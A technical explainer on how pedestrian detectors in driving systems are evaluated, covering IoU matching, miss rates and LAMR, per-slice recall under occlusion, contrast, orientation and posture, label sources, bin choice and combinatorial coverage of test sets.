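# Testing Pedestrian Detectors for Robustness to Occlusion, Contrast, Rotation and Pose

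## How a pedestrian detector works and how its misses are counted

A pedestrian detector is a program that takes a camera image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each around something it has classified as a person. Carmakers already use such detectors in driver assistance, for example to trigger emergency braking, and camera-based self-driving systems depend on them throughout a journey. Nearly all current detectors are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic operations. The settings of these operations, called weights, come from training on images in which annotators have marked the people.

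Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, put the acceptable rate of correct detection for driver assistance at about 90%, provided there are practically no false alarms. The driver can still notice the 10% of pedestrians the detector misses, but a self-driving car has no driver to do so. People half hidden by a parked car, people in dark coats against a dark wall and people in unusual postures can go undetected far more often than others. Being half hidden or seen from the side is a semantic condition, which is a property of the scene or the person that a human can name, as opposed to a pattern of pixel values. Testing a detector under a semantic condition mostly means counting its misses among the people who meet that condition, which requires some idea of what a detector outputs and an exact rule for what counts as a miss.

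### From image to boxes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first part of the network, the backbone, passes small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds the products. The network then applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result, called an activation, is the strength of the network's response at that layer and position in the image. The activations of one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map, and the next layer runs its own filters over the maps from the layer before. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger arrangements such as legs below a torso. This description is loose, because humans cannot interpret most of the features a network learns, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues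 (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*.

Feature maps usually become coarser with depth. In VGG-16, a backbone common in the 2010s, one step in the final map corresponds to 16 pixels in the image, so a pedestrian 80 pixels tall and 40 wide spans five positions by two and a half. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) argued that such a coarse grid makes a high score over a person less likely, and they removed one of the layers that shrink the map. This change and four others reduced a general-purpose detector's log-average miss rate (defined below) on the older Caltech benchmark from 20.98% to 10.27%.

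The last part of the network turns feature maps into boxes and gives each box a detection score between 0 and 1. Designs differ most in this part. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN starts from preset boxes of many sizes and proportions, called anchors, and a small network sorts them into background and candidate objects. A second stage takes the activations inside each candidate's box, scores the candidate and adjusts the box's edges. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD compute scores and box positions for the whole image in a single pass, without first selecting candidates. They are often faster and, as Braun and colleagues note, often less accurate.

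Centre-point detectors don't use preset boxes. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) built a deliberately simple one with three output maps. The centre map scores each position as the possible middle of a person, the scale map gives the person's height, and the offset map corrects the position for the coarseness of the grid.

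How a detector can miss a person depends on its design. A two-stage detector gives no final score to a person whose region it didn't first select as a candidate. A centre-point detector can miss a whole person just because its response at the middle of the body is weak.

The program then discards every box whose detection score is below a set value, called the score threshold. It also removes duplicates, because the detector responds to the same person at neighbouring positions and produces a cluster of overlapping boxes. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains.

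This step can delete real people. When two pedestrians walk close together, their boxes may overlap so much that the program treats one as a duplicate. Braun and colleagues found such cases among the errors of their best detector, and the people it lost were less than 40% hidden. A miss in the final output therefore does not prove that the network responded weakly to the person. In the same analysis, some pedestrians in awkward poses kept two boxes because the boxes differed too much in shape for the program to merge them.

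### The images and their true boxes

To count misses, testers need to know where the people really are, so annotators draw a true box around every person. Much of the material for the tests described here comes from two datasets of street images. CityPersons, by Zhang and colleagues, has 5,000 images from 27 cities, mostly German, with about 35,000 people. Each pedestrian has one box for the whole body and another for the visible part. EuroCity Persons is larger, with over 238,200 people in more than 47,300 images, taken by day and by night in 31 cities across 12 countries. Its labels include tags for occlusion and body orientation. An extension, EuroCity Persons Dense Pose, adds the positions of 17 body points, such as knees and wrists, and marks each as visible or hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used this extension to study 194,909 pedestrians.

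The German research project KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") instead rendered street scenes by computer. *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022) describes one resulting dataset, in which some scenarios deliberately vary conditions that matter for safety or reduce performance. Another is VALERIE22, for which Grau and Hagn (2023) provide pixel-accurate occlusion rates. Because the scenes are rendered, each person's properties are known exactly, but Stauner and colleagues do not claim that their dataset is complete or free of bias.

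Benchmark figures from the two photographic datasets usually refer to a "reasonable" subset of people, which each dataset defines differently. In CityPersons, it covers people at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. In EuroCity Persons, it covers people over 40 pixels tall and less than 40% hidden. Both benchmarks also leave out people who are sitting, and CityPersons leaves out other unusual postures. The scoring program ignores these people, so a box on one of them counts as neither a success nor a false alarm. A detector's headline score therefore gives very little information about how it copes with unusual postures.

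### Matching boxes to people

A predicted box rarely coincides with a true one to the pixel, so the count needs a tolerance. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that a predicted box *b* and a true box *g* share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b,g)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(b\cap g)}{\mathrm{area}(b\cup g)}$$

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and the usual minimum for a match is 0.5. This is fairly lenient, since a predicted box of the right size can slide sideways by a third of its width and still match.

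Matching proceeds greedily, from the highest detection score downwards. Each predicted box goes to the true box it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches the minimum, and each person can be matched only once. A matched box is a true positive (TP). A predicted box with no match is a false positive (FP), and so is a second box on someone already matched. A person left without a box is a false negative (FN), in other words a miss. For a score threshold τ and a test set of *N* images, the basic measures are:

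$$\text{miss rate}(\tau)=\frac{FN}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{recall}(\tau)=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=1-\text{miss rate}(\tau)$$

$$\text{precision}(\tau)=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{false positives per image}(\tau)=\frac{FP}{N}$$

Suppose an image shows three pedestrians: a woman in full view, a man half hidden behind a van, and a boy seen from the side. After removing duplicates, the detector has four boxes left. The woman's box scores 0.92 and has an IoU of 0.84 with her true box. The man's box scores 0.58 with an IoU of 0.66, and the boy's scores 0.31 with an IoU of 0.57. The fourth box scores 0.47 and surrounds a lamp post.

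| Score threshold | Boxes kept | TP | FP | FN | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 67% | 100% |

The network is the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. Raising it removes the boy's box first, then the box on the lamp post, and finally the man's box. The counts also depend on overlap. If the boy's box had an IoU of only 0.45, the lowest threshold would give two true positives, two false positives and one miss, because a badly placed box counts as a false positive and leaves its person unmatched.

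### The threshold and the log-average miss rate

On real data, the threshold can change the miss rate so much that a miss rate quoted without it means little. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors at four thresholds. ALFNet missed 7.2% of pedestrians with no threshold, 34.1% at 0.25, 43.9% at 0.5 and 60.6% at 0.75. The miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, rose from 1.2% to only 10.8% over the same range.

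Even a shared threshold does not make two detectors comparable. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading a detection score as the probability that a prediction is correct, and a score of 0.5 may reflect a strong response in one network and a middling one in another. Some of the gap between ALFNet and Cascade R-CNN could come from how each assigns its scores. It is fairer to set each detector's threshold separately, so that both produce the same number of false positives per image.

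The log-average miss rate (LAMR) builds on this idea. It takes nine levels of false positives per image, *f*, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, that is, from one false alarm in a hundred images to one in every image. At each level it uses the threshold τ<sub>f</sub> that comes closest to *f* without exceeding it, and then averages the logarithms of the nine miss rates:

$$\mathrm{LAMR}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f}\ln\,\text{miss rate}(\tau_f)\right)$$

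The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine levels of false positives per image, so a fall from 4% to 2% at one level improves the result as much as a fall from 40% to 20%. TU Delft hosts the EuroCity Persons benchmark and reports this rate for every detector submitted.

The LAMR works well enough for ranking detectors but has a weakness as a measure of safety, which Feifel and colleagues found after training 44 detectors. Some of the detectors' miss-rate curves were close together in the middle of the range and far apart at the ends, and the average gave little weight to the low thresholds a cautious operator would choose. A vehicle uses one threshold at a time, so the miss rate and the false positives per image at that threshold are more useful. The LAMR also counts a missed person on a distant pavement the same as one directly in front of the vehicle, which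 metrics weighted by danger are meant to correct.

### Why slices use recall

A figure for a whole test set can hide a bad result for a small group within it. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 pedestrians are in clear view and 50 are more than half hidden. A detector that misses 2% of the visible people and 60% of the hidden ones misses 19 visible and 30 hidden people. That is 4.9% overall, which looks respectable. Abrecht and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating separate slices. A slice is all the test pedestrians who share one condition, such as being more than half hidden, and its miss rate is calculated with the ordinary formula for those people alone.

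Precision cannot be computed separately for half-hidden people, because that would require counting the false positives that belong to them. A false positive, such as the box on the lamp post, has no occlusion, posture or facing direction, so it cannot be assigned to a group. Khoshkdahan and colleagues rejected fairness measures that need such labels because a false detection contains "no actual person". Recall can be computed for each group because every term in it refers to a real pedestrian whose properties an annotator can record.

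There are partial exceptions. Darkness and rain apply to the whole image, so a tester can count false alarms at night separately from those by day. A tester could also assign a pedestrian's properties to a duplicate or poorly aligned box on that pedestrian. But precision calculated with only those boxes as false alarms would leave out false alarms where nobody is standing, which Feifel and colleagues regard as the most disruptive for an automated vehicle.

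The results must also include false alarms, because a detector that covered the street with boxes of every size would have nearly perfect recall in every slice. Evaluators usually report recall for each slice alongside false positives per image for the whole test set, at the same threshold. A LAMR for occluded people similarly counts misses only among those people but sets its thresholds by false alarms anywhere in the images. Pedestrians outside the slice must be marked as ignored rather than deleted from the annotations, or correct boxes on them would count as false positives.

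### Robustness to a condition and brittleness

"Robustness" has two meanings, which need different tests. The first is that a detector still works under a hard condition. A detector that finds 95% of people in full view but 60% of those half hidden is not robust to occlusion in this sense, and comparing recall between the two groups is enough to show it.

Abrecht and colleagues define brittleness as a large change in the prediction after a change in the input that leaves its local meaning intact. Their examples of triggers include sensor noise, changes in lighting or weather, and deliberate attacks. They also count instability over time as brittleness. In a short stretch of video with nearly identical frames, a detector may find a person only sporadically, or the score may swing widely, which causes problems for the tracking software that receives the boxes.

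Their definition doesn't limit the size of the change, so lighting can be part of both tests. At night a pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but most of the visible evidence that she is there may be gone. It is clearer to treat night as a condition and use "brittleness" only for failures after small changes, such as a slight shift in brightness, that leave the person just as easy for a human to find.

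With that restriction, a detector can have one property without the other. It may give a man who is 90% hidden a score of 0.03 in every version of the image, in which case it fails under that condition but is perfectly stable. That failure may not be fixable, since Abrecht and colleagues count strongly occluded pedestrians among the cases that a detector using a single type of sensor may be unable to learn. The boy in the worked example is detected, but not stably. At a threshold of 0.25, recall counts his score of 0.31 as a success, just like the woman's 0.92. If a little sensor noise lowers each score by 0.07, his falls to 0.24, below the threshold, while she is still detected. He is a low-activation case as measured by the detection score, meaning a real pedestrian to whom the detector responds only weakly. A test of brittleness has to compare his score before and after the change, because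 a single count of hits and misses would record him as found.

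## Choosing the conditions and measuring them for each pedestrian

The tester first chooses which conditions to include, starting from the operational design domain (ODD), which sets out the places, weather, light and traffic in which a driving system has to work. Each condition then needs a rule for deciding which pedestrians meet it. For example, calculating recall for half-hidden people requires a rule for who counts as half hidden.

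### From the ODD to a list of conditions

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for writing operational design domains (ODDs), sorts operating conditions into scenery, such as lanes and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. It also requires comparing the test scenarios with the ODD.

Most of these headings concern the road and the weather, so the tester has to work out how they affect the way pedestrians look. Suppose the ODD is city streets with parking, from dawn to dusk, at up to 50 km/h. Parked cars will hide people's legs, low sun and deep shade will reduce contrast, people crossing the road will appear in profile, and delivery workers will bend over parcels. Wheelchair users and people on crutches also belong on the list, because the standard's definition of vulnerable road users includes people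 with disabilities or reduced mobility.

The conditions to test also depend on how the ODD treats anything it doesn't mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which include only what they list, from permissive ones, which include everything they don't exclude. If a permissive ODD doesn't mention posture, it includes people lying in the road, so the tester has to include them too.

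Testers can list the conditions in a Zwicky box, which *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) describes as a set of dimensions, each with its possible values. It cannot represent events that unfold over time, such as a child running out from behind a van. The values of each condition should be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that each pedestrian falls into exactly one combination. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) seeks this property from a formal description of the ODD. Covering every case requires an "unknown" value for people too small or blurred to label. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also assigns each combination a probability of occurring, so that testers can draw a representative sample.

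The list of possible conditions is almost endless. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (2024) divides an ODD into seven levels of detail, fine enough to treat a pedestrian's hand separately, and concludes that manual labelling at this level of detail is not feasible for terabytes of recordings. A condition is worth including if there is some reason to expect it to affect detection and the tester can measure it. In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) identified 21 candidates, 17 from the literature and four of their own. Some of these, such as fog, apply to the whole image, but occlusion, contrast, orientation and posture need a value for each person.

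### Occlusion

The occlusion ratio is the hidden share of a person's full area. With a mask (a map of exactly which pixels belong to the person), it is:

$$\text{occlusion ratio}=1-\frac{A_{\text{visible}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

*A*<sub>visible</sub> is the number of pixels in which the person is visible, and *A*<sub>full</sub> is the number there would be if nothing blocked the view. The direction of the scale often causes confusion. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) uses the name "occlusion ratio" for a formula that gives the visible share, so anyone using it has to subtract the result from 1 to get the occluded share.

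A simulator can render the person with and without the obstacle, but a photograph shows only the visible part. For CityPersons, the full-body and visible boxes therefore replace the two masks. As Gilroy and colleagues describe it, the annotator draws a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet, guessing either end if it is hidden. This line automatically produces a full-body box whose width is 0.41 times its height. The visible share is the area of the visible box divided by that of the full-body box.

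This method is quick but crude. A lamp post in front of someone's chest leaves the visible box unchanged, so the occlusion ratio stays at zero. The fixed width can also overstate occlusion. A slim man 200 pixels tall gets a full box 82 pixels wide, and if his visible box fits him tightly at 60 pixels, his ratio is 27% even though nothing is hiding him.

Gilroy and colleagues estimate occlusion from body parts instead. A keypoint model, a network that locates joints and facial features, marks 17 points on the body and scores how visible each one is. A point counts as visible if its score is high enough and it lies inside the person's mask. Visible points represent body parts, each assigned a fixed share of the body's surface adapted from a rule doctors use for burns: 9% for the head, 18% each for the upper and lower torso, 4.5% for each upper or lower arm, and 9% for each thigh or lower leg.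 On 200 images with artificial obstacles, this method's estimates were closer to the mask ratio than those of the CityPersons method. The masks came from another network, Mask R-CNN, so the comparison shows agreement between two automatic methods, not accuracy against a human reference.

The method also counts body parts as occluded when the person's own body hides them. A woman seen from the side with her far arm out of view is 9% occluded by this rule and 0% occluded by the mask formula, which compares silhouettes. Both definitions are reasonable, but the body-part rule makes the occlusion labels depend partly on body orientation. The same is true of the joint labels that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, which mark the eyes as hidden in nearly half of all pedestrians. Many of those people may be facing away from the camera.

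### Contrast and edges

For contrast, Bayzidi and colleagues convert the image to grey values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), take the standard deviation σ of the values inside the person's box, and divide by 128:

$$c=\frac{\sigma(\text{grey values in the box})}{128}$$

The standard deviation measures how far the values spread around their mean. Its maximum is 127.5, reached when half the box is black and half is white, so *c* runs from 0 to almost 1. Smajić (2022) applies the formula to the whole image and divides by 73.9 in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis from the same research. That number is the standard deviation when all 256 grey values occur equally often, although he calls it the maximum. A half-black, half-white image would score 1.73 on his scale. Contrast figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same divisor and the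 same image area.

A box around a person also contains wall, road and sky, so a high *c* may come entirely from a bright window behind a man in a dark coat. Bayzidi and colleagues' "contrast to background" separates the two with the person's mask. It computes the contrast *c*<sub>F</sub> of the person's pixels and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the other pixels in the box, and takes the difference:

$$c_{\text{diff}}=|c_F-c_B|$$

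This measure compares the spread of greys within the person with the spread within the background. Despite its name, it doesn't show whether the person is lighter or darker than the background. A plain black coat in front of a plain white wall has almost no spread on either side and scores close to 0, as does a black coat in front of a black wall. To find people who blend in, a tester should also record the difference between the person's mean grey value and that of the strip just outside the outline. A red coat and a green hedge can have the same grey value, so this difference still misses contrast in colour.

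Boundary edge strength is closer to what a tester usually wants to know. A Sobel filter compares the grey values on either side of each pixel, which gives a horizontal change *d<sub>x</sub>* and a vertical change *d<sub>y</sub>*. Their combined size is *M*, and the measure averages *M* over a thin band *B* along the person's outline:

$$M=\sqrt{d_x^2+d_y^2},\qquad e=\frac{1}{255\,|B|}\sum_{i\in B}M_i$$

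Smajić makes the band by subtracting a slightly shrunken copy of the mask from a slightly enlarged one. His settings make the band only a pixel or two wide, so if an annotator draws the outline three pixels too far out, the band misses the real edge. Occlusion also interferes with the measurement. If a man stands behind a white van, part of the band follows the edge between his coat and the van, so he gets a high value even if the rest of him blends into the wall behind him.

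### Three meanings of "rotation"

In-plane rotation is a turn within the picture, as when the camera tilts sideways. The tester usually produces it by rotating the image, and so knows the angle exactly. The tester then has to redraw the upright box around the pedestrian, which changes the box's shape. If a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 120 pixels tall is rotated by 20°, the upright box around it is about 79 pixels wide and 126 pixels tall. The ratio of height to width falls from 3.0 to 1.6, although the person's posture is the same.

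Body orientation is the direction a person faces relative to the camera. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila, in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving*, call this "rotation" when they turn simulated pedestrians on the spot. The EuroCity Persons annotations give it as an angle *a* from 0° to 360°, with 0° for someone facing the vehicle. Khoshkdahan and colleagues divide the circle into three equal shares:

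- front: *a* up to 60°, or from 300° upwards
- side: between 60° and 120°, or between 240° and 300°
- back: from 120° to 240°

How far a body leans from upright is part of its posture. Someone who has fallen is horizontal in a level street. Rotating a photograph of a standing person by 90° also makes the person horizontal, but it rotates the street too, so a test with rotated photographs cannot replace a test with people lying on the ground. If joint positions are available, a tester can measure the lean as the angle between the vertical and a line from the middle of the hips to the middle of the shoulders.

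### Posture from boxes and joints

The easiest sign of unusual posture to measure is the shape of the bounding box. Bayzidi and colleagues use height divided by width, and Smajić uses width divided by height, so a low value in one work corresponds to a high value in the other. Neither ratio can distinguish a crouching person from one standing with their arms out. In CityPersons, the full-body boxes of ordinary pedestrians have fixed proportions, so their shape gives no information about posture. The dataset's separate classes for sitting people and people in unusual postures are more useful.

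Joint positions allow finer labels. Khoshkdahan and colleagues calculate the angle between two body segments, written as vectors **a** and **b**:

$$\angle(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\arccos\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\|\mathbf a\|\,\|\mathbf b\|}$$

A knee's bend is the angle between the vector from hip to knee and the vector from knee to ankle, so a straight leg gives 0°. The stance is "non-aligned" if either knee bends by more than 12°. It is also non-aligned if the two lines from hip to ankle differ in direction by more than 10° and cross above the ankles. The crossing condition excludes legs that converge towards the feet. All other stances are "aligned". Non-aligned and aligned are rough substitutes for walking and standing, since a single image shows no movement. The elbow label is "bent" if at least one elbow bends by 90° or more, and "straight" otherwise.

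These angles come from a flat image, where a bend along the viewing direction hardly shows. If a man points at the camera, his forearm is only a few pixels long in the image, and its measured direction is mostly noise. Khoshkdahan and colleagues expect this to affect only a few bent joints, but the problem may be larger for stance. When someone walks towards the camera, one leg is in front of the other, and the legs can look parallel. About two-thirds of their pedestrians are seen from the front or back, so a fair number of walkers may be labelled as standing. This would also make the stance label depend on body orientation.

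### Where the labels come from

| Source | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | High, and rises with every pedestrian | Guesses about hidden parts; different people draw the line in different places |
| Simulator records | Programming at the start, then very little | Exact values, but barely visible people may be missing; only the properties the simulator contains |
| Keypoint and mask models | Low, plus a manual check of a sample | Failures on blurred, small or camouflaged people |

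Gannamaneni and colleagues call human labels for real images expensive and time-consuming, though they give no prices. An earlier fairness study cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues labelled fewer than 5,000 pedestrians per dataset by hand. Khoshkdahan and colleagues labelled about 40 times as many automatically, using rules based on body joints, although the joints came from an annotated dataset. Human judgement also varies, particularly for occlusion, because annotators have to imagine the hidden part and public datasets use different categories.

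With a simulator, testers can look up pedestrians' properties instead of estimating them. The driving simulator CARLA did not link the pedestrians in an image to their properties, so Gannamaneni and colleagues added a virtual sensor. It sends out 200,000 rays per scene, identifies the pedestrians they hit, and looks up each one's age group, gender, skin colour and clothing colours. The rays can miss people who have only a few visible pixels, leaving them without a record, and a test of heavy occlusion then loses its hardest cases. The records also describe the digital figure, not its appearance in the image. A green shirt is still recorded as "green" at night, so testers have to compute contrast from the pixels.

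The easiest way to label real images is with models, including networks that compare pictures with written descriptions. But Gilroy and colleagues report that their models become less confident when a person's outline closely matches the background, and sometimes miss the person altogether. The test is meant to examine these people, among others. If the labelling model and the detector under test have similar designs, they may well miss the same people. Those people then drop out of the slice, which makes its recall look better than it is. To avoid this, testers can start from boxes drawn by humans and put anyone the model could not label in an "unknown" group.

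Labels from any source need an error rate. Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked theirs by looking at random examples but published no error rate. CityPersons has no full masks, so Smajić estimated occlusion with a linear formula based on the area of the full box, the number of visible pixels, and the shares of the box's rows and columns that contain no part of the person. He fitted the formula to rendered pedestrians, and on other rendered pedestrians it was off by 0.096 on average. He could not check it on the real images he needed it for.

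### One pedestrian from pixels to a row of values

We return to the boy from the previous section's worked example, whose detection score was 0.31. He faces the road with one arm stretched out in front of him, and a bollard hides his right shin and foot. His full-body box is 60 pixels wide and 120 tall. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that he has a uniform grey value of 50, the wall and the bollard have a value of 60, and a bright window in the corner of the box has a value of 200.

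His full mask has 3,200 pixels, of which 2,880 are visible, so his occlusion ratio is 1 − 2,880/3,200 = 0.10. The box method gives 0 because his other foot still reaches the ground, which makes the visible box as large as the full box. Smajić's formula gives 0.11 with or without the bollard, because it relies mainly on empty rows and columns and the bollard creates none. Its closeness to 0.10 is therefore a coincidence.

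The boy fills 40% of the box, the wall and bollard another 40%, and the window 20%. The standard deviation of the grey levels in the box is 58, which makes the contrast 0.45. Without the window, the standard deviation would be 5 and the contrast 0.04. The window also raises the contrast to background, to 0.52. The Sobel filter turns the step of 10 grey levels along the boy's outline into a value of about 40, so his boundary edge strength is 40/255, or 0.16. A step of 64 levels or more would give the maximum edge strength of 1.

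His annotated orientation is 80°, so this is a side view. His knees bend by 4° and 7°, both under the limit. From hip to ankle, his left leg runs 4 pixels forward and 51 down, and his right leg runs 5 back and 50 down. The angle between them is 10.2°, and the lines cross above his ankles, so his stance is non-aligned.

| Condition | Value | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion ratio, from masks | 0.10 | slightly hidden |
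| Contrast in the box | 0.45 | medium |
| Contrast to background | 0.52 | medium |
| Grey difference at the outline | 10 levels | very low |
| Boundary edge strength | 0.16 | low |
| Height divided by width | 2.0 | slightly wide |
| Body orientation | 80° | side |
| Legs | 10.2° apart | non-aligned |
| Larger elbow angle | 25° | straight |

Two of the entries are questionable. The contrast figures place him among people who are fairly easy to see, but the outline shows that he almost blends into the wall. The stance depends on the position of his right ankle, which the annotator had to guess because the bollard hides it. If the ankle were one pixel further forward, the angle between his legs would be 9.1°, and the stance would change from "non-aligned" to "aligned".

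### Choosing the bins

The categories in the table need boundaries, and the ranges between these boundaries are called bins. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental emergency-braking system, uses three distances (under 25 metres, 25 to 50, and over 50), three walking speeds, three starting points, six types of pedestrian, five walking directions and three vehicle speeds. Even these coarse bins produce 2,430 combinations.

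This growth is the main reason to use few bins. A cell is one combination of values of several conditions. Six conditions make 729 cells with three bins each and 15,625 with five. The 194,909 pedestrians of Khoshkdahan and colleagues would average about 267 per cell with three bins and about 12 with five, and some cells would have fewer because the pedestrians are not evenly distributed. In a cell of 12 pedestrians, one extra miss raises the miss rate by about eight percentage points.

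Label errors also limit how narrow the bins can be. If occlusion estimates are off by 0.1 on average, bins 0.1 wide will put a large share of people in the wrong bin.

However, bins that are too wide can hide a failure. If the only boundary is at 35% hidden, people who are 40% and 90% hidden fall into the same bin, and its miss rate depends mostly on how many of each the test set contains. Orientation bins can have the same problem. The three-way split above counts someone walking diagonally towards the car at 45° as a front view, whereas SMIRK treats that direction as a separate value.

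Boundaries between groups are easiest to defend if they mean something outside the dataset. Smajić gives the stopping distance at 50 km/h as 40 metres in normal braking and 27.5 metres in an emergency, and either figure would be a sensible boundary for distance. So would a limit from a written safety requirement. Where there is no such figure, a fair substitute is to make the groups equal in size. Khoshkdahan and colleagues split their pedestrians at a height of 110 pixels because this gave two groups of roughly the same size. Three or four groups per condition is a reasonable start, with the boundaries fixed before anyone sees the detector's results. Otherwise it is easy to move a boundary until a bad result disappears.

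The raw measurements should stay in the file next to the categories so that later testers can redraw the bins or do without them, as Bayzidi and colleagues did when they plotted recall as a smooth curve against each measured value.

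## Checking whether a test set covers the conditions

Once every pedestrian has a row of categories like the boy's, the tester can see which kinds of people are missing from the test set. Recall for half-hidden people seen from the side is unreliable if the set contains only two of them, and it can't be calculated if the set contains none. Condition coverage is the share of the required values, or combinations of values, for which the test set has enough pedestrians.

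### Counting bins, pairs and cells

The tester counts the pedestrians in each bin of each condition, then in each combination of bins. The tester excludes combinations that cannot occur in the ODD and lists the remaining ones that have no pedestrians or too few. The tester then adds collected, simulated or edited images to fill these gaps and repeats the count.

The number of combinations depends on how many conditions the tester combines at a time, usually written *t*. Let *V<sub>t</sub>* be all possible combinations of values from *t* different conditions, *N*(*v*) the number of pedestrians with combination *v*, and *m* the smallest number that counts as enough. Then *t*-way coverage is:

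$$C_t=\frac{\left|\{v\in V_t : N(v)\ge m\}\right|}{|V_t|}$$

With *t* = 1, this is single-condition coverage, and with *t* = 2 it is pairwise coverage. When *t* equals the number of conditions, each combination is a full cell.

Suppose occlusion has four bins, and contrast, body orientation and posture have three each. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 cells. Occlusion forms 12 value pairs with each of the other three conditions, and those three form nine pairs with one another, so there are 36 + 27 = 63 pairs. Each pedestrian has a value for every condition and therefore belongs to six pairs at once. Even so, covering all 63 takes at least 12 pedestrians, because occlusion and contrast alone form 12 pairs and each person supplies only one of them. Twelve well-chosen people are enough:

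| Occlusion | Low contrast | Medium contrast | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | front, upright | side, bent | back, sitting |
| Slight | side, sitting | back, upright | front, bent |
| Half | back, bent | front, sitting | side, upright |
| Heavy | front, sitting | side, upright | back, bent |

The same 12 people do much worse once the tester combines three or four conditions:

| Conditions combined | Combinations | Fewest pedestrians needed | Coverage by the 12 (*m* = 1) |
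|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 63 | 12 | 100% |
| 3 | 135 | 36 | 36% |
| 4 | 108 | 108 | 11% |

For example, nobody among the 12 is heavily hidden, low in contrast and seen from behind.

The minimum also gives a quick way to check published figures. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values in one of its requirements. But that requirement has six pedestrian types and five walking directions, which form 30 pairs, and 25 scenarios can contain at most 25 of them. The coverage is therefore incomplete unless the tool excluded some of those pairs.

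The saving from working with pairs grows quickly with the number of conditions. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, give an example with 20 conditions of three values each, which form about 3.49 billion cells but only 1,710 pairs. Their own measure, *k*-projection coverage, looks at *k* conditions at a time, just as *t*-way coverage does, but lets the tester require more examples of some values than of others. Each value has a weight, and the required number *w*(*v*) for a combination is normally the product of its values' weights:

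$$\mathrm{cov}_k=\frac{\sum_{v\in V_k}\min\big(N(v),\,w(v)\big)}{\sum_{v\in V_k}w(v)}$$

If every weight is 1, this equals *C<sub>t</sub>* with *m* = 1 and *t* = *k*. With larger weights, a half-filled combination gets half its credit, and surplus pedestrians add nothing. The list of gaps is more useful than the score, because a test set with a serious gap can still score highly. With equal weights, it can score 98.4% with no pedestrians in one of the 63 pairs, such as heavily hidden and low in contrast.

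### Impossible combinations and real gaps

Some missing combinations should not count as gaps. In a small example, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka mark one cell with an X because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a single-lane road. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing automated driving, also excludes combinations that happen not to exist in the chosen ODD, such as a roundabout with pedestrian crossings when the map has none.

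Excluding combinations as impossible raises coverage without adding images, because it reduces the denominator. If five of the 63 pairs are empty, coverage is 92%, and declaring all five impossible makes it 100%. Each exclusion therefore needs a written reason that holds throughout the ODD. Never having seen a combination is not enough, because rare combinations can still occur, such as a person in a wheelchair behind a parked van. An empty cell also does not show that the detector is weak there, since it performs well on some rare combinations.

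Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied the whole procedure to a simulated scene in which a child crosses in front of a car. Their ten conditions, which include street surface, rain and contrast to the background, allow 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet or icy roads always reflect light removes 2,304 of these combinations, but only two of the 323 value pairs. The open-source program PICT generated 21 test cases that cover the remaining 321 pairs. The team's eight existing scenarios covered 175 of these pairs (54.5%), and PICT added 15 more scenarios to cover the rest.

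They also drew test cases at random to imitate unplanned driving. Twenty-one random cases missed about 28 pairs on average, and 50 still missed about three. One hundred cases usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. Real driving probably misses more, because the random draw gave every value of a condition a fair chance of appearing, while some values rarely occur on city streets.

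Existing datasets have gaps too. Gladisch and colleagues checked Cityscapes, which supplied the images for CityPersons, by recording whether each of 34 labelled classes was present or absent in each image. For any two classes there are four combinations of present and absent, which gives 2,244 in total. The training images covered 89.8% of these and the validation images 82.9%. Part of the shortfall comes from a poor list of requirements, because several of the missing combinations involve labels that have the same value in every image. The recording vehicle, for example, is always visible, and adding images without its bonnet would hardly improve a pedestrian test. The check also records only whether classes appear in the same image, so it can count a person and a wall as present together even when the wall hides no one.

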